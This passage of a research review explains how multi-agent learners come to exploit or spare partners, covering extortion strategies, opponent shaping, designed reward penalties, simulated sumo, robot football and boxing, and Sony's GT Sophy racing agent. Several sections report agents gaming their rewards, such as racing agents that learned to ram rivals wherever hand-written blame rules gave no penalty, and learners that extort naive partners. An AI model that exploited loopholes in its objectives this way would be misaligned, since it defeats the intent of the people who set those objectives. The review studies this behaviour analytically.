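which gives x = 7/11. The extortioner scores (7/11) × 3 + (4/11) × 5 ≈ 3.73 per round, and its partner scores (7/11) × 3 ≈ 1.91. Their gains over 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

No other way of playing earns the partner more than 1.91. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with χ = 5 against partners that changed their play in small steps to raise their own score. In every run the partner reached its best possible score of 1.59 and the extortioner got 3.94, although Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. Extortion therefore produces a tolerant partner. In the χ = 3 example, a partner that considers only its own score learns to accept a defection in four rounds out of eleven.

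A partner who hopes the extortioner will settle for less can refuse the arrangement by defecting, which hurts both players. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. Refusing doesn't help against an extortioner that never changes its strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computers. The extortionate program scored higher than a generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a machine.

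An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. If both players enforce the equation above with χ = 3, each one's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Each player therefore gets 1 point, the same as when both always defect.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, studied this problem in a population, using a related coercive strategy that holds its partner's score at exactly 2. It beats Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one, in every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two coercive players get 2 each. When strategies spread in proportion to their scores, the coercive strategy died out and Pavlov took over from every starting mix.

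However, if Pavlov defects by mistake against a partner that always cooperates, it gets 5 points. That counts as a good result under its rule, so it keeps defecting. Evolution can therefore eliminate extortion while favouring a strategy that exploits a completely tolerant partner.

Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners persisted only in very small populations (up to about ten players, given the values used in the study), where outscoring a rival matters more than scoring well. In larger populations, extortioners helped cooperation get started because they could replace constant defectors and then be replaced by more cooperative strategies.

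The outcome was different when the two players came from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them. If the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to whatever their hosts did, and the hosts came to extort them, taking more than 90% of the surplus on average. Extortioners in the same population don't play each other in this setting, so they avoid the penalty for meeting their own kind. They also have to change slowly, because a host that adapted quickly would switch to constant defection once its microbes cooperated, and the microbes would then stop cooperating. Differences in learning speed are also common in machine learning, for example when researchers freeze one agent and train another against it.

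### Learning agents that shape their partners

Two simple agents that each learn from their own score tend to end up defecting. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 training runs with pairs of these "naive learners" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −2. The pairs ended up defecting and averaged about −2 per round.

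Foerster and colleagues attribute this failure to each agent treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. The agents' initial behavior probably matters as well. An untrained partner acts more or less randomly, so its moves hardly depend on the learner's earlier moves, and it does not retaliate when the learner defects. Both agents are in effect tolerant at first, and each can learn to exploit the other before either has learned to retaliate.

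The method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, known as LOLA, gives an agent a way to anticipate its partner's learning. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be their expected returns. A naive agent adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent instead raises

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇V²

Here Δθ² is the partner's next learning step, and η is the size of that step. The step moves θ² in the direction that raises the partner's return fastest. That return also depends on θ¹, so agent 1 can influence which way the partner's policy moves. If agent 1 punishes defection, the partner's next step is towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. Retaliation can therefore be worth learning even when it loses agent 1 points in the current round.

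Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. After a round in which only one agent had defected, that agent usually cooperated in the next round and the other defected. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retelling of unexpected results in AI research, reports that this rediscovery of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers.

The agents learned this restraint in the sense that their reward did not favour cooperation. But the designers built in an assumption about how the partner learns, and in the basic version also gave each agent access to the partner's policy. *COLA* (2022) points out that the assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes the other is a naive learner that it can influence without being influenced.

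Anticipating a partner's learning also makes it easier to exploit that partner. A LOLA agent has a small advantage over a naive learner, averaging −1.30 to the learner's −1.52. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which has no built-in model of the partner's learning and learns by trial and error how its own play changes the partner over many updates. M-FOS scored −0.51 against a naive learner, which scored −2.14. The naive learner did worse than if it had defected in every round, which would have guaranteed it at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating enough, then exploited it.

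When M-FOS played against itself, it settled on tit-for-tat. It thus reciprocated with a partner that could shape its behavior in return, but extorted a partner without that ability. A partner swap should reveal this difference in an agent that has learned to exploit.

Both methods build in some knowledge of how the partner learns. LOLA models the partner's next update, and M-FOS must change slowly while its partner learns quickly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped both requirements in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier rounds, on games of 100 rounds. Each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner −1.

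Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed partner, whose probabilities of cooperating at the start and after each possible outcome were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced and had to work it out from the partner's moves. Most of the fixed partners were worth exploiting. The payoffs and the random draw imply that always cooperating beats always defecting in the long run against only about 7% of them.

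The learning agents nevertheless came to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms, each run ten times. They ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners, and also when the fixed partners stayed but each agent was told at the start of a game whom it was facing.

To find out why, the researchers first trained an agent only against fixed partners. It learned to identify its partner during a game and switch to the most profitable response. They then froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still change its behaviour within a game, and the new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation the frozen agent's best response. As with the hosts and microbes, the side that adapted faster did worse. The new agent earned about 1.25 points per round with one algorithm, which is more than mutual cooperation yields,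 and about 0.9 with the other.

Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two of these extortioners against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners earn only the payoff for mutual defection because neither changes its strategy. The networks in this experiment could still adapt within a game, so each cooperated more under pressure from the other, and further training reinforced the cooperation. Cooperation was less stable with the standard algorithm, and some pairs trained with it later fell back into defection.

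This explains why the two altered versions failed. An agent that never needs to work out what its partner is like has no reason to adapt during a game. Its partner then can't extort it, but there is also none of the mutual pressure that leads to cooperation.

The designers of this experiment chose the agents' partners, and the agents learned restraint by playing against them, but they applied it selectively. Partway through training, agents in the mixed pool tried to extort their partners at the beginning of a game. They then became more cooperative with other learning agents but defected heavily against fixed partners that didn't behave like tit-for-tat. The studies of young rats with drugged partners did not include this comparison. By training with a varied pool of partners, the agents learned both to cooperate with partners that respond and to exploit partners that don't.

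Weis and colleagues used one game with two actions and kept the payoffs fixed, so the evidence doesn't show how the agents would behave with more at stake. Other researchers have begun to apply opponent shaping to language models.

### Restraint that designers build in

Designers who want agents to hold back towards passive partners can change what happens after a defection or change the reward itself. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, took the first approach by giving agents reputations. They simulated 50 Q-learning agents, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority, who met in pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give up 1 point so that the other gained 10, and could base this choice on the other's group and reputation. A fixed rule then classed the donor as good or bad.

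Under a rule called stern judging, agents earn a good reputation by helping good agents or refusing to help bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. An agent that tolerates bad agents by helping them therefore gets a bad reputation itself. Smit and Santos ran 50 simulations of 250,000 interactions for each rule they tested. Stern judging produced high levels of both cooperation and fairness. They measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

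A small change to the rule could make the outcome unfair. When stern judging applied only within groups, and a simpler rule between groups counted all cooperation as good and all defection as bad, cooperation often ended up benefiting only the majority. The agents were equally self-interested under either rule.

The program assigned reputations using these rules, which Smit and Santos call social norms. The agents learned how to do well under the rules but didn't create or enforce them. The learning method also credited each benefit an agent received to that agent's own most recent action in the same kind of situation, which made it easier to connect giving with receiving. An agent in this simulation can cooperate throughout simply because a bad reputation lowers its payoff.

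Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward instead. They adapted a formula from economics for people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i's reward rᵢ becomes

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The α term subtracts points when others are ahead, and the β term subtracts points when the agent itself is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt. Because the agents collect rewards at different moments, the comparison uses a running total in which older rewards gradually fade.

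The strongest results came with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. In a group of five, an agent 10 points ahead of everyone else loses only 0.5 points to guilt. An agent 10 points behind one other agent and level with the rest loses 12.5 points to envy.

Groups of five agents played two games in which they collected apples worth 1 point each. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when fewer apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents could also fine each other, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the agent being fined. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

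Guilt worked well in *Cleanup*. When all five agents were guilty, two of them regularly cleaned the river. In *Harvest*, where restraint means leaving apples unpicked, guilt helped only a little. A single envious agent was enough there because it fined agents that picked too much. The fines, however, used up much of the group's gains. Envy didn't help in *Cleanup*, since fining an agent for staying in the orchard does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

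The designers built this restraint into the reward as a guilt penalty, which responds to an unequal outcome rather than a particular act such as a collision. Guilt also works without retaliation. In a separate two-player test, guilty agents pressed a button that gave their own apples to the other player, who could do nothing for them in return. Selfish agents had no reason to press it. The benefit of guilt in *Cleanup* disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty.

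The envious agent's fines are weak evidence that it had learned a norm. It loses 1 point when it fines another agent, but removing that agent's 10-point lead reduces its envy penalty by 12.5 points. It therefore gains from punishing agents that are ahead, whether or not they broke a rule. Agents that pick heavily are often ahead in *Harvest*, which may be why the fines protected the apples.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation only when nearly the whole group had it. A guilty agent that keeps cleaning the river while others pick apples is close to a partner with g = 1. A selfish agent in the same group can stay in the orchard and leave the cleaning to the guilty ones.

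## Sumo, football and boxing: contact with no rule but winning

In 2017, Bansal and colleagues trained simulated wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers that could knock each other over. After an early phase, these agents were rewarded for little except winning, whereas the rewards of Hughes and colleagues' guilty and envious agents also took others' results into account. Later researchers have moved such contests onto real robots that play football and box.

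### The 2017 contests

Bansal and colleagues used two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints and a humanoid with 17. Each agent observed its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the position and joints of its opponent. The pairs played four games:

- In *Run to Goal*, the agents start face to face and race to opposite ends of the field.
- In *You Shall Not Pass*, one agent runs and the other blocks. A blocker that stops the runner but has fallen over by the end gets 0 instead of +1000.
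- In *Sumo*, each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring.
- *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout.

The other games use the same 1000-point wins and losses as sumo, apart from that exception and two bonuses for the goalkeeper.

An untrained humanoid can't stand, so it almost never wins by accident and has no successes to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a temporary reward for basic movement. At step t the agent receives

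rₜ = αₜ sₜ + (1 − αₜ) R

where sₜ is the movement reward and R is the result of the contest, which counts only at the last step. The weight α falls steadily to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training.

The movement reward includes a small deduction for hard contact. For the humanoid, it is 5 × 10⁻⁷ times the squared contact force, with each force reading capped at a size of 1. A hundred readings at the cap would deduct 0.00005 points, while standing upright earns 5. The deduction comes from earlier work on teaching single bodies to walk with no other agent present. It disappears with the rest of the movement reward.

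The agents became rough without being specifically rewarded for it. Humanoid wrestlers learned a stable stance and knocked opponents down with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Ants used their legs to topple opponents. Blockers raised an arm to stop runners, and the runners eventually learned to duck under it.

When Bansal and colleagues kept the movement reward throughout training, the wrestlers learned only to stand up and move towards the centre of the ring. They clearly lost to wrestlers rewarded mostly for the result of the match. The wrestlers that kept the movement reward were less aggressive because they earned points for standing, and nothing suggests that they had learned to spare an opponent.

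In *Run to Goal*, humanoids tried to avoid each other and only occasionally collided. They had reason to avoid contact even without restraint, because a collision can knock a runner over and both runners lose 1000 points if neither reaches its goal. In *Sumo*, humanoids with the same kind of body used their heads as weapons because knocking the opponent down wins the bout.

### Why winning gives no reason to hold back

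Let w be a wrestler's chance of winning. A draw costs as much as a loss, so its expected return, ignoring discounting, is

1000w − 1000(1 − w) = 2000w − 1000

Because only w matters, training makes harder pushes more likely whenever they raise w, however hard the opponent lands. The agent has a reason to ease off only when more force would lower w, for example because a wrestler that throws its weight forward may fall or miss an opponent at the edge of the ring. Easing off in this way isn't bounded force, because the limit comes from the wrestler's own balance and not from a partner or referee. If balance is all that holds a wrestler back, giving it a steadier body should make it push harder.

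The draw rule also removes any benefit from leaving an opponent alone. Two wrestlers that kept apart until time ran out would each lose 1000 points, the same as if they had been knocked down. Bansal and colleagues also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a win delayed by 100 steps is worth about 61% as much. A wrestler therefore gains by ending a bout quickly, unlike a playing rat, which would lose something it enjoys.

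The reward also gives wrestlers no reason to go easy on weak opponents. Knocking down a beginner earns the full 1000 points, so a wrestler would gain nothing by handicapping itself to keep the bout going. The best range of past opponents to train against depended on the body, and humanoids did best with those from the more recent half of training. They won 63% of their bouts on average against humanoids trained with other ranges, compared with 25% for those that had faced only the newest opponent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the oldest humanoids were poor practice because they couldn't stand and lost within a few steps.

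A zero-sum game can still penalize fouls. If a referee took 100 points from a wrestler for roughness and gave them to its opponent, the rewards would still sum to zero. The sumo reward gives no reason for restraint because it depends only on the result.

A later variant had a more detailed reward but still no fouls. In *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems*, Wang, Das and Millard (2023) trained a four-legged agent to help one wrestler push another out of a square arena. The agent earned points when the opponent moved away from it and when it or its partner advanced. It lost points for standing still. A win added 500 points and a loss took away 400. The researchers limited force directly by giving each body a fixed range, from ±0.18 newtons for the four-legged agent to ±0.22 for the opponent. The agent had a reason not to shove its partner, because the team lost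 if either of them left the arena.

### Skill that carries over

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether sumo training was useful outside the ring. They placed a trained humanoid wrestler alone in simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and replaced its observations of the opponent with zeros. A gust came every 50 steps and then faded by 10% per step. For comparison, they put a second humanoid, trained only to walk, in the same wind. They ran 200 trials of up to 500 steps at each wind strength.

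In the weakest wind, the wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. In the strongest wind, three times as strong, the averages were 123 and 95. The comparison somewhat favours the wrestler, because the walker had learned to move forward, not to hold its ground. Still, the wrestler had clearly learned balance that helped it against wind as well as other wrestlers.

This is transfer of skill. To test restraint, researchers would need to give the wrestler an opponent, ideally one that had stopped resisting, and measure how hard the wrestler kept pushing. Bansal and colleagues released their trained agents, so others could try this without training new ones.

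### Agents that stopped attacking

In the survival game from *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023), some agents almost entirely stopped trying to kill each other. The agents are discs in a walled room, each with a short-range weapon and limited health. They can pick up items that restore health. A circular safe zone shrinks until it vanishes, and agents outside it steadily lose health, so none survives forever.

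Fanti varied the reward and the condition for ending an episode:

| Variant | Reward | Episode ends when | Opponent within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, low competitiveness | +1 per step alive | Both are dead | Almost always attacked |
| Two agents, medium competitiveness | +1 per step alive, −1 per step dead | One is left | Almost never attacked |
| Two agents, high competitiveness | As medium, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | One is left | Inconsistent, with some early kills |
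| Two teams of two, all three levels | As above, shared within the team | Both teams are dead (low) or one team is left (medium and high) | Usually attacked |

The low-competitiveness agents attacked even though they got no reward for a kill, while the medium-competitiveness agents, which Fanti calls "pacifist", held back. The rule for ending the episode explains this better than the labels do. At medium competitiveness, a kill ends the episode, so the killer stops receiving 1 point per step. If both agents could have survived another 300 steps, the killer misses out on 300 points. The two agents' returns differed by only 1 point, so they had almost the same interest in keeping each other alive.

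At low competitiveness, an agent keeps collecting points after killing its opponent. Attacking carries no penalty, and a dead opponent can't strike back or take the healing items. In the team games, killing one of two opponents doesn't end the episode either. Fanti offers a different explanation for the team games, that a teammate's death does not directly reduce the shared reward, but also says the result may be due to chance.

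The high-competitiveness variant is harder to explain. Fanti argues that the kill bonus was too small, because an agent could earn much more by surviving. That is true of the raw total. But the learning algorithm discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which makes even endless survival worth at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, the same as the bonus. An agent that survives for T steps and then kills its opponent receives about

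100(1 − 0.99ᵀ) + 100 × 0.99ᵀ = 100

whatever T is. For an agent sure of getting the kill, it hardly matters whether it attacks now or later. This may be part of the reason why some episodes ended in an early kill and in others the agents never fought.

The pacifist agents could still attack. In the version without boxes to break, they struck repeatedly at empty space but nearly stopped when an opponent came within reach, so they were using less force than they could. But the lost reward works like a penalty, and agents trained without that loss attacked. Agents that weighed a kill against the reward it would lose them would be expected to behave this way, although Fanti trained separate agents for each variant and did not change the reward for agents that were already peaceful.

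The evidence is also limited. Fanti judged the agents' conduct partly by watching episodes, and trained each variant for 10 million steps, far fewer than in comparable work. All agents in a game shared the same network, so a peaceful agent never trained with a partner that had learned separately. Fanti expects that fighting might return if the agents had more practice with the end of the game, when the safe zone is too small to share.

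### Robot football

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained teams of two to play simulated football with physical contact between players switched off. This made fouls impossible, so the matches needed no complicated rules about contact, and Liu and colleagues found that it also made play more dynamic. The agents learned to coordinate with teammates, but they had no chance to learn either roughness or restraint.

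In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained agents entirely in simulation to play one-against-one football, then ran them on real 20-joint miniature humanoids, which can collide with each other. The agents first learned to get up from the ground and to score against an untrained opponent, then combined these skills by playing against earlier versions of themselves.

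Here the reward did discourage getting in the opponent's way, through an "interference" penalty that applied within 1 metre of the other player, much like Gran Turismo Sophy's collision penalty. A separate penalty on knee torque protected the robot's own joints.

In one test with the real robots, Haarnoja and colleagues placed a motionless opponent halfway between the agent and the ball. The agent walked around it in all ten trials and scored in nine. When the opponent stood to the side, the agent walked straight to the ball and scored in 13 of 14 trials. The agent took account of where the opponent was, but it had several reasons to avoid contact. Bumping into the opponent could have knocked the agent over or delayed it, and in training it would have risked the interference penalty. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to train a second agent without that penalty and then give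 both agents a chance to win the ball with a shove.

Other football rewards discourage contact mainly as a danger to the robot itself. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) lists penalties of 1000 for falling, 100 for pushing a joint past its limit, and 100 for a collision on any body part except the feet. In a match, the collision penalty would discourage a shoulder charge, whether or not it hurt the opponent, but not a kick to the shin, because the feet are exempt.

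### Robot boxing

Hitting the opponent is the point of boxing. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to box, then ran the trained policies on two real Unitree G1 robots, each with 29 joints. The August 2026 version of the paper describes the real bouts in the most detail.

Training had three stages. First, a controller learned to copy recorded movements of professional boxers. Second, another network learned to compress these movements into codes of 32 numbers, and a decoder learned to turn each code into joint positions. Third, the boxing agent practised hitting an opponent that stood still, then boxed against another learning agent. It chose codes instead of controlling its joints directly, so it could produce only movements that the decoder had learned. Each agent trained against a mixture of its opponent's latest strategy and an average of that opponent's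 earlier strategies.

An earlier version of the paper, Yin, Cao and colleagues' *RoboStriker* (2026), sets out the reward for the practice against a standing opponent. The agent earns points for facing the opponent, approaching it, punching towards it and landing a hit. A hit counts only if

- the contact force on the agent's fist is above a threshold,
- the contact force on the opponent's torso is above the same threshold, and
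- the fist is moving towards the torso fast enough relative to the agent's own body.

The speed condition keeps the agent from earning points by leaning on its opponent or pushing it. It resembles a boxing rule, but it excludes gentle contact instead of dangerous contact. In this part of the reward, a hit just above the thresholds earns as much as a far harder one. No term in the reward penalizes harm to the opponent.

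The incentive changes once the agents box each other. A bout ends when any part of a boxer other than its feet touches the ground, so a harder punch is useful if it knocks the opponent down. Yin and colleagues describe this stage as strictly zero-sum and give its exact reward terms only on a project page. Their published measures do not favour restraint. One is the share of attempted punches that land with more than 10 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object, with no upper limit on the force. Another is the share of time an agent spends facing its opponent at striking distance, so a boxer that backed away from a staggering opponent would score worse.

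When Yin and colleagues tested a boxing agent that had practised only against the standing opponent, the fully trained agent beat it in 95% of bouts. Young rats whose partners had been drugged also missed something they would have learned from partners that fought back. Win rates measure the boxing agent's loss of skill, but not whether it had also become rougher.

The main safeguards in *RoboStriker* are constraints on the controller. Agents that set all 29 joint positions directly often lost their balance, and in a standard test they landed only 14% of their punches. The full system landed 69% and beat them in every bout. The decoder prevents much of this flailing, but the movements it learned from professional boxers include punches.

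Yin and colleagues set the stiffness and damping of each joint on the real robots in proportion to the joint's inertia. These settings affect how hard a joint pushes when blocked. They also started each robot in a stiff standing position to avoid sudden changes in torque when the boxing began. These measures help keep the robots stable, and none depends on how badly the opponent has been hit. Yin and colleagues report that the robots boxed stably, but give no measurements of punch force or damage to either robot.

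## Gran Turismo Sophy: teaching a racing agent not to ram

In 2020, engineers at Sony AI began training an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), to beat the best human players of *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic PlayStation racing game. The agent had to race within inches of other cars without ramming them, since referees can slow down or disqualify a driver who does. The first versions were too timid and the next ones too rough. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished agent, and Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) covers the earlier failures.

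### What stewards punish and what the reward pays for

In serious Gran Turismo races, human referees called stewards review each incident and decide who deserves a penalty. A penalized car must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. The rules allow a little accidental contact. Beyond that they are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affected the cars over the next few moments.

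Racing etiquette is therefore a norm, but nobody had written it down precisely enough to turn it into a reward. The agent received only a signal from the game that it had touched another car, with no information about who was to blame or whether a steward would have penalized the contact.

Other parts of the reward made ramming attractive. The agent earned points for its progress along the track, but with that reward alone it learned to follow a fast car instead of risking a crash by overtaking, so Wurman and colleagues added a passing reward. For each rival between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead, the agent gained points for every metre it made up and lost points for every metre it conceded. The formula uses only the change in distance between the two cars, so the agent earns the same passing reward for gaining 15 metres whether it drove better or the rival spun.

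No part of Sophy's reward depended on the final result. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) reports that rewarding agents only for winning made training unstable and led the agents to concentrate on interfering with one another.

### Too timid, then too rough

The engineers began by penalizing GT Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it. They tested these agents against some of the best players at Polyphony Digital, the company that makes the game. The agents sometimes braked while a rival was passing, followed other cars too cautiously or gave way when someone came close. Being hit also lost them points, so they did best by staying away from any driver who might hit them. Sony AI worried that human opponents would learn to exploit this, since a driver who knows that a rival will always yield can steer towards it.

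To show the effect more clearly, the engineers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, let the other cars pass, and then drove around the track alone. A count of collisions would rank this agent as the cleanest driver, although it had learned nothing about sharing a corner.

The engineers then tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent had caused. They considered training a classifier, a program that would predict who was to blame for a collision, but they didn't have enough labelled examples. Instead they wrote rules by hand, based on the few examples they had and their conversations with stewards. Under every variation they tried, the agents found ways to hit other cars without a penalty. Wurman and colleagues report that the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more the resulting agents seemed much too aggressive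 to stewards and test drivers.

The condition for when ramming is worthwhile, Δp × W > q × c, helps explain why agents drove worse under better rules. A rule about blame sets q, the chance that a contact leads to a penalty, to zero for every contact that it classes as harmless or as the rival's fault, so any gain from such a contact makes it worthwhile. Suppose a rule judges 95% of ordinary collisions correctly. Training will change the mix of collisions, because the agent will learn to cause more of the 5% that the rule gets wrong.

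Just over a week before a public race against top human drivers in July 2021, the team tested its latest agents at Polyphony Digital again. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked anyone who tried to pass. The testers said officials would disqualify them from the real event for poor sportsmanship. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says the agents crashed into opponents "on purpose". That needn't imply hostility, since an agent that had learned which collisions gained ground without a penalty would have driven the same way.

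### The final mix of penalties

In the week that remained, the engineers changed the reward, trained new agents and picked the best of them. The new reward included up to three collision penalties, which the engineers weighted by hand and added together.

The *any-collision penalty* is −1 whenever the agent touches another car, regardless of fault. Touching two cars at once still counts as −1.

The *rear-end penalty* applies when the agent touches a car that is ahead of it. For each such car i, it is

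−‖v − vᵢ‖²

where v is the agent's velocity and vᵢ is the other car's. If the agent runs into the back of a car while going 2 m/s faster, the penalty before weighting is 4. At 10 m/s faster it is 100, or 25 times as much. An agent that can no longer avoid a collision therefore still benefits from braking, since halving the difference in speed removes three quarters of the penalty.

The *unsporting-collision penalty* applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fast track used for the 24 Hours of Le Mans. The agent received −1 if it ran into the back or side of another car on a straight, or if it collided with another car in a bend, unless the other car hit it from behind. Wurman and colleagues had first tried a larger any-collision penalty on this track, but it made the agent very timid.

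| Contact | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting (Sarthe only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs into a slower car ahead on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent hits the side of a car level with it on a straight | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent hits a car ahead of it in a bend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another car runs into the agent from behind | Yes | No | No |

In the last case, the agent loses points for contact that a steward would blame on the other driver. This is unfair, but it closes the loopholes because any contact now loses the agent points. An agent that braked hard in front of a rival to get the rival penalized would lose points as well. The engineers kept this penalty small so that the agent wouldn't go back to avoiding everyone, and relied on the other two penalties to punish clearer offences more heavily.

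In early tests, a penalty for every collision made the agents timid. It later stopped having that effect, which Sony AI attributes to better practice opponents and to the agent's improved skill at driving near other cars. That improvement came partly from a larger network and partly from better information. One early version received only the distances to other cars along a set of rays, which didn't directly show whether the car in front was slowing down. The final version received the position, velocity and acceleration of each nearby car. Without that information, an agent has to choose between keeping its distance and risking a collision, whatever its reward.

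Later work also suggests that clean driving depends on what an agent can perceive. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes an agent for *Gran Turismo 7* that sees other cars through a camera view. At Sarthe, it spent more time in contact with other cars than a human champion. GT Sophy spent less time in contact than this agent because its precise data helped it avoid collisions at the first corner.

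### Training without the penalties

To test how much the penalties mattered, Wurman and colleagues trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all. Teams of four such agents raced at Sarthe against four copies of the GT Sophy that competed in October 2021. Each result is an average over ten seven-lap races. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough indicator of contacts that stewards might punish.

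The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed parts of the penalty. Test drivers and stewards judged the altered agents much too unsportsmanlike. These agents drove the same cars and had the same passing reward as GT Sophy, so the missing penalties are the obvious explanation. Practising against other cars did not teach the agents to hold back when nothing in the reward discouraged contact.

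### Choosing opponents to practise against

Penalties alone weren't enough either, because an agent also has to predict what other drivers will do. Self-play produces strong agents in many games, but Wurman and colleagues found plain self-play inadequate for racing. Copies of the same agent brake for a corner at almost the same point, while a human may brake a fraction of a second earlier.

A small difference in when two cars brake is enough to cause a crash. Suppose they approach a corner at the same speed, 3 metres apart, and both can slow down by 15 m/s every second. If the car in front brakes 0.2 seconds before the car behind, the car behind is closing at 3 m/s by the time it starts to brake. It hits the car in front about a second later, unless it brakes harder or steers away. An agent that has only followed copies of itself has had no reason to leave a margin for this difference.

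Wurman and colleagues point out that one driver's mistake in racing can lead to a penalty for another, unlike in chess and Go, where a player benefits from an opponent's mistake.

The researchers therefore assembled a mixed group of opponents that included agents from earlier experiments and the game's built-in AI, which is slower than GT Sophy. In some exercises, simple controllers drove the other cars along a set path, such as the left side of a straight, so that the agent learned to pass on either side. Choosing opponents by hand is a basic form of league training.

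The team also measured how much the choice of training opponents mattered. It trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups and raced them in teams of four against the October GT Sophy at Sarthe. The eight finishing positions in a race were worth 39 points in total, so a score of 19.5 was a tie.

| Practice opponents | Team score | Questionable collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in AI only | Middling | Many |
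| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Not very competitive | More than with the mixed group |
| Built-in AI and well-behaved earlier agents | Best of the three | Fewest |

Sony AI compares the effect of the aggressive opponents to "learned helplessness". The agents had learned that a collision was likely whenever another car was near, so they kept away from other cars and lost ground. The any-collision penalty probably contributed, because it also applied when another car hit them. A driver that keeps ramming such an agent makes yielding the agent's best response, much as an extortioner does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

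The agents had little reason to retaliate. Shoving a rival back would have led to another collision penalty, and any later benefit hardly counted because GT Sophy's training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9896 for every tenth of a second. A reward ten seconds away was worth about 35% of its full value, and one a lap away, nearly two minutes later, was worth less than a hundred-thousandth. Teaching a rival to behave better on the next lap could not make up for the penalty, so the restraint in GT Sophy's driving can't be the kind that tit-for-tat produces.

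The collisions of agents that had practised only against the built-in AI are harder to interpret. Wurman and colleagues write that these agents learned to be too aggressive. Sony AI says the built-in AI behaved too uniformly to prepare them for any other opponent, which sounds more like clumsiness than aggression. Both explanations could be true. Baum and colleagues suggest that in such cases one should check whether collisions cluster where the agent gains an advantage from them, which would help to distinguish the two.

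The comparison favored the mixed group, because all the agents raced against the October GT Sophy, which had trained with that same mix. They also raced on only one track. The choice of practice opponents seems to have mattered less than the penalties. The scale on the published chart for the missing penalties runs to 120 questionable collisions, while the scale on the chart for the practice opponents runs only to 50.

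### The races against human drivers

Four copies of GT Sophy raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers at two events in 2021. Each event had three races, and the last, at Sarthe, counted double.

| Event | Humans | GT Sophy | Contact infractions by humans | Contact infractions by GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2021 | 86 | 70 | One | Two, plus one warning |
| 21 October 2021 | 52 | 104 | One, plus two warnings (Sarthe) | Two (Sarthe) |

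The October infractions are the ones Wurman and colleagues report for Sarthe, the race with the most incidents. The agents got more penalties than the humans both times, but the numbers are far too small to show which side drove more cleanly. They do show that GT Sophy had become an acceptable competitor, unlike the agents in the failed test.

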